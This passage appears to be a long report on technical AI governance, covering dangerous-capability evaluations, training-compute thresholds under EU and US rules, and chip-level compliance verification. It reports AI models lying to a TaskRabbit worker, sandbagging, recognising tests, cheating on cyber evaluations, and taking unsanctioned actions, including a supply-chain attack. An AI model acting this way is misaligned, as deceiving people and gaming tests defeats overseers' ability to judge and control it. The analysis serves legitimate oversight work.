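Attendance figures give only a rough idea of the field's size. They include students, company staff and people who came for a single talk, so they can't be compared with the 2022 estimate, and a similar headcount for 2026 is hard to find. But a subject that one guide could once cover in a few pages now fills a conference programme.

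Research attention is uneven in at least one area where AI is applied. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, searched for research on evaluating AI systems that help conduct foreign policy, for example in crisis diplomacy. They screened 79,954 records, mostly titles and abstracts published between 2018 and April 2026, and used a language model to help judge the 1,370 most promising. They found 12 papers directly on the subject, mostly about assessment. They checked 500 rejected records and found none they should have kept, although a search of abstracts can still miss relevant work inside a paper. Their subject is narrow, so the result can't show that attention is uneven across the whole field.

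### Political choices in technical dress

Both papers led by Reuel reject "techno-solutionism," which treats social problems as engineering tasks. Reuel and Bucknall say that solving every problem in their catalogue would not solve AI governance, and would leave open, for example, how to include the countries that AI affects in international decisions about it.

Reuel and Bucknall decline to judge whether the policies they discuss are desirable, so their definition of technical AI governance covers tools for good and bad rules alike. A reliable way to keep a recommendation algorithm within China's "mainstream values" would count as progress in the field if one accepted that aim. They mention a similar risk in their own proposals, since hardware that lets a government monitor the largest training runs could also let it spy on people who use the same chips for legitimate purposes.

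In a comment on the 2022 careers guide, a software engineer who had moved into AI policy wrote that the guide listed many tools but included little about who would use them and how to make sure they did so responsibly. The author replied that the forum's technical readers probably had limited interest in governance questions and would think about the effects of their work anyway, but added that this might be too optimistic.

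Another commenter gave an example of technical work hindering a political agreement. During negotiations on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, engineers helped design the system for detecting nuclear explosions. According to the history the commenter cites, they sought more technical perfection than the governments needed, which delayed the talks and let opponents say that the treaty's guarantees weren't good enough. AI researchers could make the same mistake if they treated every possible way around a rule as a reason to wait.

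The objection is strongest when a seemingly technical number also depends on a policy choice. The Code's 200-token limit depends both on how watermarks work and on how many false accusations and missed fakes the drafters thought Europe should tolerate. A computer scientist can calculate the error rate at 200 tokens, but has no special authority to say which rate is acceptable. Bucknall argues for a two-way exchange between technical experts and policymakers. In his example, a compute threshold, experts propose ways to count compute, policymakers reply that they want to cover only a handful of models, and the experts revise the method.

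Technical work can also show that a problem needs no new technology. One member of MIRI's team studied more than twenty ways to verify restrictions on AI research. MIRI reports that the easy option that stood out was legal protection for whistleblowers, which requires no technical research. This suggests that the field does not favour technical fixes regardless of their merits.

### A third track?

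Reuel and Bucknall define their field to exclude work that directly makes AI systems safer, unless it supports governance. If funders and universities took this boundary too literally, people trained to verify chips might have as little contact with alignment researchers as policy researchers once had. The organisers' wish for their own venue could also separate the two groups, because people who attend the same conference tend to read and hire one another.

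In practice, safety research and governance already overlap. Reuel and Bucknall's grid includes models that resist harmful changes. An alignment researcher would call work on that resistance safety research, while a regulator might make it a condition for letting a company publish a model's weights. MIRI, which alignment researchers founded, does technical governance work, and FAR.AI, which also runs alignment workshops, organised its first Washington conference with three policy think tanks. The ICML workshops put governance papers in front of machine learning researchers who would not go to a policy conference.

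The link to government is less certain. An official who needs help with a rule is unlikely to look for it at a machine learning conference, although the 2025 workshop did invite people from governance institutions. On the policy side, Pozniak and Sania of Harvard's school of government also used Reuel and Bucknall's categories to argue that technical researchers had neglected the use of AI in diplomacy and war.

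## Did methods for testing dangerous capabilities come too late?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests an AI model for abilities someone could use to cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. The EU and, for a time, the United States made developers run such tests or report their results. The method is recent enough that most steps in its development can be dated to the month, so it is a good case for checking whether governance methods came late.

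### How an evaluation works

Testers would go through roughly five steps to find out whether a new model would help an untrained criminal break into a company's network.

1. Threat model. The testers describe who would do the harm, how, and what stops that person today. An amateur may have the motive but not the skill to find a weakness in the company's software, and a model might supply the skill.

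2. Proxy task. Testers can't attack a real company, so they choose a safe stand-in. In a "capture the flag" challenge, engineers hide a piece of text on a deliberately vulnerable computer, and the model succeeds if it finds the text. The UK's AI Security Institute, or AISI, also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long sequence of attacks. For biological weapons, testers use knowledge questions or harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills.

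3. Elicitation. This means getting the model's best performance. Testers rewrite prompts, ask the model to reason step by step, and build a scaffold, which is software that lets the model run commands, see the results and try again. AISI gives its testers a checklist that covers fixing egregious failures and making sure the model uses its tools properly.

4. Human baseline. A score of 50% means little until one knows how well people do on the same tasks. AISI grades its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need, from apprentice level up to about ten years. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, instead times skilled people on each task and reports the length of task that a model completes half the time.

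5. Decision rule. Someone has to decide in advance what a given result will lead to. Company safety policies do this with capability thresholds, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports finding in every policy it had studied by August 2024. In a typical rule, a company that finds its model has crossed a threshold must add safeguards before releasing it.

The decision rule also determines who bears the burden of proof. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests had not ruled out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, even though the tests had not shown that they could.

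### Why a low score is weak evidence of safety

Testers know a model can break into the test network if it does so without cheating, but if it fails, they know only that it didn't succeed with the prompts, tools and budget they used.

Chance alone can mislead testers. If a model succeeds at some attack in 5% of attempts and testers let it try ten times, there is about a 60% chance (0.95^10) that every attempt fails and they report a score of zero. A criminal who lets the same model try 100 times has a 99% chance of at least one success. To be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1%, the testers would need about 300 failures in a row. Even that is enough only if the attempts are independent and no criminal is better at prompting than the testers.

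A tight testing budget has a similar effect. AISI and the security company Irregular found that evaluators need to let recent models generate a great deal of text, at considerable cost, to see what they can do in cyber tasks. In mid-2026, AISI reported that raising the limit on computing power changes the measured capability of AI agents and how fast the most advanced models appear to improve.

A model's own behavior can also make a test unreliable. Bengio and colleagues write that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. In late 2025, AISI compared ten ways to detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms. It is also hard to hide from a model that it is being tested. In April 2026, AISI described putting the open-source agent OpenClaw inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment.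 Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

Models can also inflate their scores by cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a way around the task gets credit for a skill it may not have, so testers have to read transcripts as well as count successes.

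Finally, the public may use a somewhat different model from the one testers saw, because developers can train it further after the tests and users can connect it to new tools. According to techUK (2024), a British technology trade association, AISI meant its results as early warnings of potential harm, not as labels of "safe" or "unsafe", and it left release decisions to the developers.

### From the first tests to the first legal duties

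In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, started a project called ARC Evals. OpenAI gave the project early access to GPT-4 and described the results in GPT-4's system card, a document about the model's risks, in March 2023. The testers examined whether the model could gain resources, copy itself to other computers and avoid being shut down. In one exercise, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to ask for help solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

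ARC Evals found the versions of OpenAI's model it tested ineffective at copying themselves. This first well-known test had most of the weaknesses that later testers worried about: the results were preliminary, the testers couldn't fine-tune the model (train it further for the task), and they had no access to the version OpenAI released. ARC Evals became a separate organisation in late 2023 and took the name METR.

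In May 2023, Toby Shevlane and colleagues from several AI companies, universities and non-profits published *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*. They distinguished dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which test what it tends to do. They argued that developers should use both when deciding how to train and release models.

The first legal duty followed five months later, in October 2023, when Executive Order 14110 told developers of the most powerful models to report the results of red-team tests to the US government. The order also asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, for guidance on those tests. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, told NIST that there were "few authoritative or widely recognised definitions" of an evaluation or a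 red-teaming exercise, and offered its own definitions of five terms. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Response to US AISI RFC* (2024) shows that experts were still commenting in September 2024 on draft guidelines for managing misuse risk that followed from the order. Those guidelines were still a draft when President Trump revoked the order.

The EU AI Act's duty to evaluate the riskiest general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, a little over two years after Shevlane and colleagues' paper.

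The basic method for testing dangerous capabilities came before the legal duty, by five months in the United States and about 26 in the EU. Agreement on how to use the method well came after the duty. Companies began publishing safety policies in September 2023. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) encouraged them to publish details before the AI Safety Summit that November. METR records that sixteen companies agreed in May 2024 to publish such policies, and that twelve companies had done so by December 2025.

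Testers acknowledged that their methods were new. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published in July 2024 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says researchers had only "started to align" on such practices. Three months later AISI called model evaluations "a new and rapidly evolving science". An international network of government institutes finished its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), almost three years after the American order and nearly a year after the European duty took effect.

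### The state of testing in 2026

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world. This is partly because the tests are only proxies for what a model can do in real conditions. A model might do well on isolated hacking challenges but fail to navigate a real company's untidy network, or do badly on them but still write very persuasive fraudulent emails.

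They also describe an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but society may suffer serious harm while they wait for conclusive data. Better evaluations would ease this dilemma but couldn't end it, because laboratory tests can't measure how many criminals will actually use a model or how well their victims will defend themselves.

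Karnofsky (2024) had described much the same dilemma in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* and proposed a way to handle it. He thinks that research alone could easily take decades to produce a mature understanding. He therefore argues that companies should adopt rough if-then commitments, notice what goes wrong and revise them, much as they release and improve their products. He admits that the early versions will often lack thorough justification, and suggests that critics look instead at how often companies revise their commitments and whether they resolve the questions they leave open. This seems sensible for voluntary policies but is harder to apply to a legal duty, since regulators can't easily fine a company for falling short of a standard that is due to change.

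Some tests are now too easy for the strongest models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned in May that its current tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours of skilled human work. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, testers can tell that its limit lies beyond them, but not where. Longer tasks are expensive to build because somebody has to design a task that takes a skilled person weeks and then pay skilled people to do it.

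Rapid progress makes this worse. In December 2025 the UK government reported, in DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that the length of some cyber tasks AI systems can complete on their own was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, if a set of test tasks takes a year to build, models will be able to complete tasks nearly three times as long by the time it's ready as they could when work on it began. By May 2026 the AI Security Institute had found that the doubling was speeding up and that recent models exceeded its earlier trends.

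Tests themselves have also become dangerous, so a team testing whether a model can attack computer systems must now be able to contain it. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber evaluation. In October it published an account of why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued a supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other people's systems depend on) in that incident. AISI has since changed the security of its evaluations and says that work remains.

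In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, AISI said that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems, especially because risks now emerge earlier, during development. Testers usually examine a finished model shortly before release, which can be too late. By then the developer's own staff may have been using the model for months, and agents running on it may already have done damage. AISI is not seeking to mandate requirements, but it hopes its guidance will help establish practices that could later inform formal standards.

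Anthropic argued in a paper published on 13 November that single-prompt tests and counts of refusals may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model might refuse a harmful request at first, then comply after a user gradually changes the context.

### Who does the testing?

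Demand for evaluations grew while these problems remained unsolved. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh list recent laws in the EU, California, New York and Connecticut that are making evaluation a core part of governing frontier AI. These laws don't necessarily require independent testing. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how much they involved outside evaluators, but doesn't require an outside audit. Garcia and Singh complain that safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors the companies choose.

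An audit requires more than a good test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks that should hold up even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. It concludes that even the best outside assessments today lack features that are standard in more established industries. AI auditors also can't simply borrow existing standards because, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out, most standards for managing AI risk were written for narrow systems before frontier models existed.

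In September 2026, the leaders of frontier AI companies called for slowing the pace of AI development and promised to let in embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's to a company's training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the promise but warns that it may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if the company ignores their findings in its decisions. Apollo, which does this kind of testing and so has an interest in the outcome, wants evaluators to verify or falsify specific safety claims and publish what they find. Testing specific claims would give evaluators a definite question to answer, whereas general access might produce only impressions. Brookings, a Washington think tank, makes the same point in the title of its commentary, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

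Garcia and Singh worry more about who picks the auditor. An auditor who depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. They propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Part of their reasoning is that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so Congress should give agencies a firm role in overseeing private auditors. Because the fee scheme is voluntary, a company that expects a bad result could presumably stay out.

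Access to models is insecure even for governments. AISI sees models before release under voluntary agreements. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, reports in September 2026 said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. AISI wrote that month that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. In October the UK's AI minister said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

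### Could the work have started earlier?

One defence of the field is that there was little to test before models had dangerous capabilities. The UK government's figures give this some support, since the best models completed under 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and about 50% in 2025. A model from 2018 would surely have scored zero, and designers can learn almost nothing about a test's quality when every model scores zero. Early researchers were thinking of cleaning robots, not language models, so they might also have tested the wrong kind of system. Karnofsky's view that risk management matures through use supports this defence.

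Testers could also recover some of the early data despite starting late. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released since 2022, although the institute was founded only in late 2023. Testers went back and measured some older models, but they could not warn anyone before those models came out.

But the defence doesn't cover every gap. Pozniak and Sania point out that AI systems entered foreign-policy work before anyone had built adequate ways to evaluate them there. These systems are capable enough to test, but testing them is difficult because diplomats disagree about what counts as a good outcome and governments keep the relevant work secret. Pozniak and Sania suggest splitting the work into smaller tasks that evaluators can test separately and leaving people to combine the results.

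The pieces of an ordinary capability test also differ in how much they depend on a strong model.

The statistics could have come much earlier. The calculation about ten failed attempts is textbook probability. In 2025 AISI published HiBayES, a tool that uses hierarchical Bayesian modelling, which pools results from related tasks so that testers can learn more from a few attempts at each. In 2026 it published a tool that stops a test once its estimates are precise enough. Medical researchers had been using both ideas for decades. The exception is the problem of checking AI models that grade other models' answers, which could not arise until such models existed. AISI published a method for it in 2025.

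Researchers could have collected human baselines somewhat earlier. People were solving capture-the-flag challenges long before language models could, and a research group in 2020 could have recorded how long novices and professionals took. Some of those tasks would be useless by now, but testers in 2023 could have compared GPT-4's results with the human ones. The threat was already known, since Brundage, Avin and their co-authors had written about automated hacking in 2018.

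Elicitation depends most on the models available. Nobody could have worked out how to build a good scaffold for an agent before models could use tools, and step-by-step prompting became well known only in 2022. Experimental habits don't depend on particular models. For example, AISI asks its researchers to report negative results as well as positive ones so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments.

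Access rules didn't require any technical advance. The 2020 report led by Brundage and Avin had already recommended outside audits and red-team exercises. Yet the GPT-4 testers couldn't examine the final model, and in 2026 a government institute still depends on voluntary agreements. More researchers probably wouldn't have fixed this, though. Companies had little reason to open their models to outsiders, or to sign even a well-drafted access contract, until governments and the public began to press them.

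The problems that worry testers most in 2026 would probably have been the hardest to prepare for. No one could have studied how models recognise tests before there were models that did. But alignment researchers had anticipated a version of the cheating problem, which the 2016 paper on accidents listed as reward hacking. Christiano, who co-wrote that paper, later founded the organisation behind ARC Evals, so the first well-known tests of dangerous capabilities came out of the technical track. This counts against the idea that technical researchers were too cut off from governance to do such work. An earlier start might have given officials in 2023 agreed definitions and a set of human baselines, but testers in 2026 would probably still lack tasks hard enough for current models.

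## Did methods for counting training compute come too late?

Counting the arithmetic used to train a model is easier than testing what the model can do. It takes only a few facts about the model or the computers it was trained on, and researchers published methods years before any legislature needed them. Lawmakers still had to decide which arithmetic to count, where to set a threshold, and how well the total indicates danger.

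### Two ways to count

One way starts from the model. A dense language model uses all its parameters (its weights) for every token it reads. For each parameter and each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction. It then works backwards through the network to find out how to correct the parameter, which takes about four more operations. So:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

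The other way starts from the machines and works for any kind of model:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations it could do per second in ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that speed it reaches in practice. Chips run below peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data.

Suppose a company trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Counting from the model gives:

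6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 10% below the EU's line of 10^25. Now suppose the company used 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 2.592 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about that of Nvidia's H100. At 35% utilisation, counting from the machines gives nearly the same answer:

10^4 × (2.592 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP

The match depends on the 35% utilisation figure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30 to 50%. For this company's chips, that range gives between 7.8 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. An outsider who knew only the number of chips and the dates couldn't tell whether the model was above or below the threshold. The company's own engineers can estimate the total much more accurately from their logs.

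The company also used a model of the same size to write 5 trillion tokens of synthetic text, from which it picked some of its training data. Writing text needs only the prediction step, which takes about two operations per parameter and token, so the total was 2 × 10^11 × (5 × 10^12) = 10^24 FLOP. The company then spent 5 × 10^23 FLOP on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The extra 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP brings the total to 1.05 × 10^25, so the EU now presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. On the same chips, the extra work would take about five days.

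### Counting before there were rules

Both methods for counting training compute had been published by 2018, when Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez used them in OpenAI's post "AI and Compute". They counted operations directly when they knew enough about a system. Otherwise they multiplied chip time by peak speed and an assumed utilisation, usually 33%. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had trained for five to six days on two graphics cards. At a peak speed of about 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP per second per card and 33% utilisation, that comes to roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP. They found that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, had used about 300,000 times as much.

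Amodei had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" two years earlier, so this part of the groundwork for compute thresholds came from the technical track. The post was also meant for policymakers. It argued that "we must get out ahead of these trends", and alongside it OpenAI advertised jobs for policy researchers as well as engineers.

In July 2018, Carey noted in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that the largest experiments were doubling in size every three and a half months, and argued that such growth would soon become unaffordable. Growth was indeed slower over a longer period. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives a doubling time of about six months, which is still a 350-million-fold increase over 13 years.

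Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. The requirement had halved about every 16 months because researchers had found better ways to train. This is a reason to distrust any fixed FLOP threshold, since it corresponds to a more capable model each year.

On 20 January 2022, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues published *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, which turned the two methods into a guide that others could follow. They recommended assuming 30% utilisation for large language models and 40% for other models, though they were uncertain which rate was best. They also collected estimates for many published systems, and Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* used the same two methods to study them. The main obstacle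 was that many research papers didn't report the compute used. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* asked researchers to publish the figures consistently, partly to provide "a tangible lever" for regulation.

Methods for counting training compute did not come too late. The guide came out 21 months before the US executive order of October 2023, and the post it built on came out more than five years before the order.

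### Where the thresholds came from

Executive Order 14110 told companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they trained mainly on biological sequence data. These figures were provisional until the Commerce Department could define better ones. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cloud providers also had to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second. At 35% utilisation, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in about 33 days, so the two limits describe roughly the same scale of project. No publicly known model had passed 10^26 when President Biden signed the order, so the reporting duty was aimed at the next generation of models.

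The EU reached its figure differently. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) describes how the Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but set no separate duties for the underlying models. Uuk's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, was among those that pointed out the gap in August 2021. The European Parliament proposed tiers of duties for foundation models in June 2023, and negotiators agreed on a special tier for systemic risk that December.

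The compute threshold for that tier, 10^25 operations, is ten times lower than the American one. At the time, it covered GPT-4, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10^25, and few other models. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a threshold just below GPT-4's estimated compute fit the definition in 2023. Neither the Act nor the American order shows in its text how its threshold was derived.

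The Commission did explain how it chose a lower threshold. The Act puts some duties on every general-purpose model, and its preamble suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should usually count as one. To convert this into a compute figure, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) draw on eight widely used models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. Estimates of their training compute range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the Commission settled on 10^23.

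Its examples also show why officials preferred compute to parameter count alone. The smallest model was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest, with more than six times as many parameters, was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that the draft had proposed a threshold of 10^22. After a public consultation, and with advice from a pool of experts set up by its Joint Research Centre, the Commission removed from its examples several models that universities and non-profits had trained purely for research. The remaining examples supported a threshold ten times higher. Officials used a published method, showed the data and changed the number after criticism.

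Later lawmakers mostly followed the American figure. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, report that California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. South Korea's government also chose 10^26, in a decree under its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. Schwab and colleagues also use this threshold, with outside estimates of training compute, to decide which countries host a frontier developer. They exclude France and Canada because Mistral and Cohere fall below it.

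There is much less agreement about how much compute should make a training run illegal. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them specify amounts of training compute, and their outright bans start anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Two of these four would ban the hypothetical model, at 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, and the other two would require the company to get a licence or accept monitoring. The model would be too small for California's frontier rules to apply.

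### Deciding what to count

The Act's preamble says that training compute includes work done to improve a model before release, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". This wording leaves many cases unclear. The Commission published its detailed answer in the guidelines on 18 July 2025, 19 months after negotiators had agreed on the tier and 15 days before the duties took effect.

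As a general rule, the European Commission wants developers to count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Some of the specific cases are less obvious:

- If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100.
- If it builds a model from existing weights, it counts the compute that went into those weights.
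- It can leave out synthetic data that anyone can access, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.
- It can leave out evaluations and red-teaming, failed experiments, and research that only taught its staff something.
- It can leave out the training of a "parent" model whose skills it distils into a smaller one, and the training of reward models, which score another model's answers.

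These details can decide whether a duty applies. If the hypothetical company had put all its synthetic text online, it could subtract 10^24 FLOP. Its total would then fall to 9.5 × 10^24, below the threshold, although the model would be the same. The rule on distillation could matter even more. A company could train a very large model for internal use, distil it into a smaller one and sell only the smaller one. It would have to count the compute spent generating private training text with the large model, but not the compute spent training the large model.

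*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (February 2025) had recommended treating several of these cases differently. Like an earlier Commission document, it favoured counting teacher models used for distillation. It proposed leaving out the compute behind freely available resources, and activities that a company undertakes only to reduce risks to society. The second exclusion might cover training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, which counts under the guidelines because it changes the model's parameters. Leaving such training out would remove a small reason to skimp on it, but officials would then have to judge why a company had done each piece of work.

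The paper also recommended an itemised account, and suggested that regulating developers or whole families of models might work better than regulating single models. The Commission asks for one figure with two significant digits and a description of how the developer reached it. It accepts estimates that are, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. A company could report 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25.

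A developer should estimate its total training compute before the main training run starts, track it throughout the model's life, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold. If the hypothetical company had planned its synthetic data and reinforcement learning from the start, it could not wait until the last five days of work to see whether the rule applied.

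Officials could certainly have settled some questions about counting training compute sooner. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, so by 2018 anyone counting its compute had to decide how to treat data that a model makes for its own training. Failed experiments and safety tests were not new either. But reinforcement learning and synthetic data used a small part of the compute budget for most language models in 2022, so an early accounting standard might have overlooked them.

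The delay probably did limited damage in the EU, because the Commission could not enforce the duties for their first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

### Poor proxy or first filter?

Critics of compute thresholds have a stronger case against using training compute to judge risk than against the methods for counting it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* disputes three assumptions that a legislator must make to set a threshold: that someone can reliably measure or report training compute, that the threshold separates riskier systems from safer ones, and that it will continue to do so. The paper's objection on measurement is mainly that regulators depend on developers' own figures, which is more a problem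 of checking compliance than of arithmetic.

The EU's compute threshold is already dated. If the largest training runs double every six months, they grow about fortyfold in the 32 months from December 2023 to August 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the threshold. Epoch AI concludes that regulators who use a fixed threshold must either cope with a large number of models or raise it over time.

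Yet Hernandez and Brown's work on efficiency suggests the opposite. If language models improved at the rate they found for image classifiers, which is only a guess, then by August 2026 a developer could match the abilities of a 10^25 model from December 2023 with a quarter of the compute. A government worried about a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, would have to lower its threshold to about 2.5 × 10^24, while one that wants to watch only the most advanced models would have to raise it. The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, and the Commission says it doesn't read this as a fixed level, which favours raising the threshold. Raising it would exempt some models as dangerous as GPT-4 from the extra duties.

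Compute is also an unreliable way to rank models released close together. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, although GPT-5 was more capable. This was likely because OpenAI put more effort into reinforcement learning and less into the size of the underlying model. A threshold between the two would have covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one, while a threshold well below both would have covered both. The finding is therefore a stronger objection to high thresholds meant to single out a few models than to a low one that selects many for closer examination.

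Counting training compute also misses improvements made after training. A user can get better answers from the same model by letting it reason for longer, or by running it many times and keeping the best result, without adding to the training total. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews existing regimes and finds that all count training compute but none attaches a duty to inference, the compute spent on running a model. The private synthetic text in the worked example is a partial exception, because the EU counts inference if its output is used for training.

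Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this criticism. *Beyond Training* itself calls thresholds a useful pre-screen for finding models that may be highly capable. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" and uses it because developers can estimate it fairly easily. They can also estimate it before training, when there is no model to test. Epoch AI cites the link between training compute and benchmark scores as evidence that the proxy is informative.

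The law also lets officials correct the filter's mistakes. A developer whose model exceeds the higher threshold can argue, for instance with benchmark results, that the model isn't among the most advanced. The developer must produce the evidence, its duties continue while the Commission decides, and it can't win by promising safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. For the lower threshold, officials can consider what a model does. A chess program trained with 10^24 FLOP is not a general-purpose model, and neither is a model that only transcribes speech.

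This defence depends on someone carrying out the closer examination. A filter that lets through too many models can work if regulators can quickly clear the harmless ones, which takes staff and good evaluations. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because its developer has no reason to come forward. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, February 2026) reported from an internal document that the Commission had given lower priority to the criteria for designating models with systemic risk. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to change the threshold, but by April it had not committed to doing so.

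## Did methods for checking compliance come too late?

A company can count its training compute correctly and still report a false total by leaving a month of training out of its logs. An official who read the logs would find nothing wrong. Visiting the data centre would not help much either, because training a useful model and training a criminal one take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data (Shavit, 2023, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*).

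To check compliance, an inspector has to learn something about the code, the data and the finished weights. Developers guard these closely, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. A verification scheme has to let the inspector confirm that the developer followed the rule while revealing almost nothing else.

Checking compliance is easier when a government is dealing with companies on its own territory, since it can demand access by law. According to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind a generative AI service offered to the public, although no outside evaluator has a continuing right to be present in a lab during training. No government has such powers over a rival state, and that state might help its companies cheat. Most of the designs below are for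 this harder case.

### From chip to inspector

Shavit, then at Harvard, published his scheme in March 2023, seven months before the American executive order. The Chinchilla in his title is a language model trained with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

The scheme starts on the chip. A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so developers split its weights across many chips, each of which always holds an up-to-date piece. At random moments, perhaps once every ten days on average, a chip's firmware (the basic software that controls the hardware) would pause the chip and copy its piece to the developer's storage. The firmware would also compute a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice only that exact piece could produce, and save it where the developer can't alter it. The timing must be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot.

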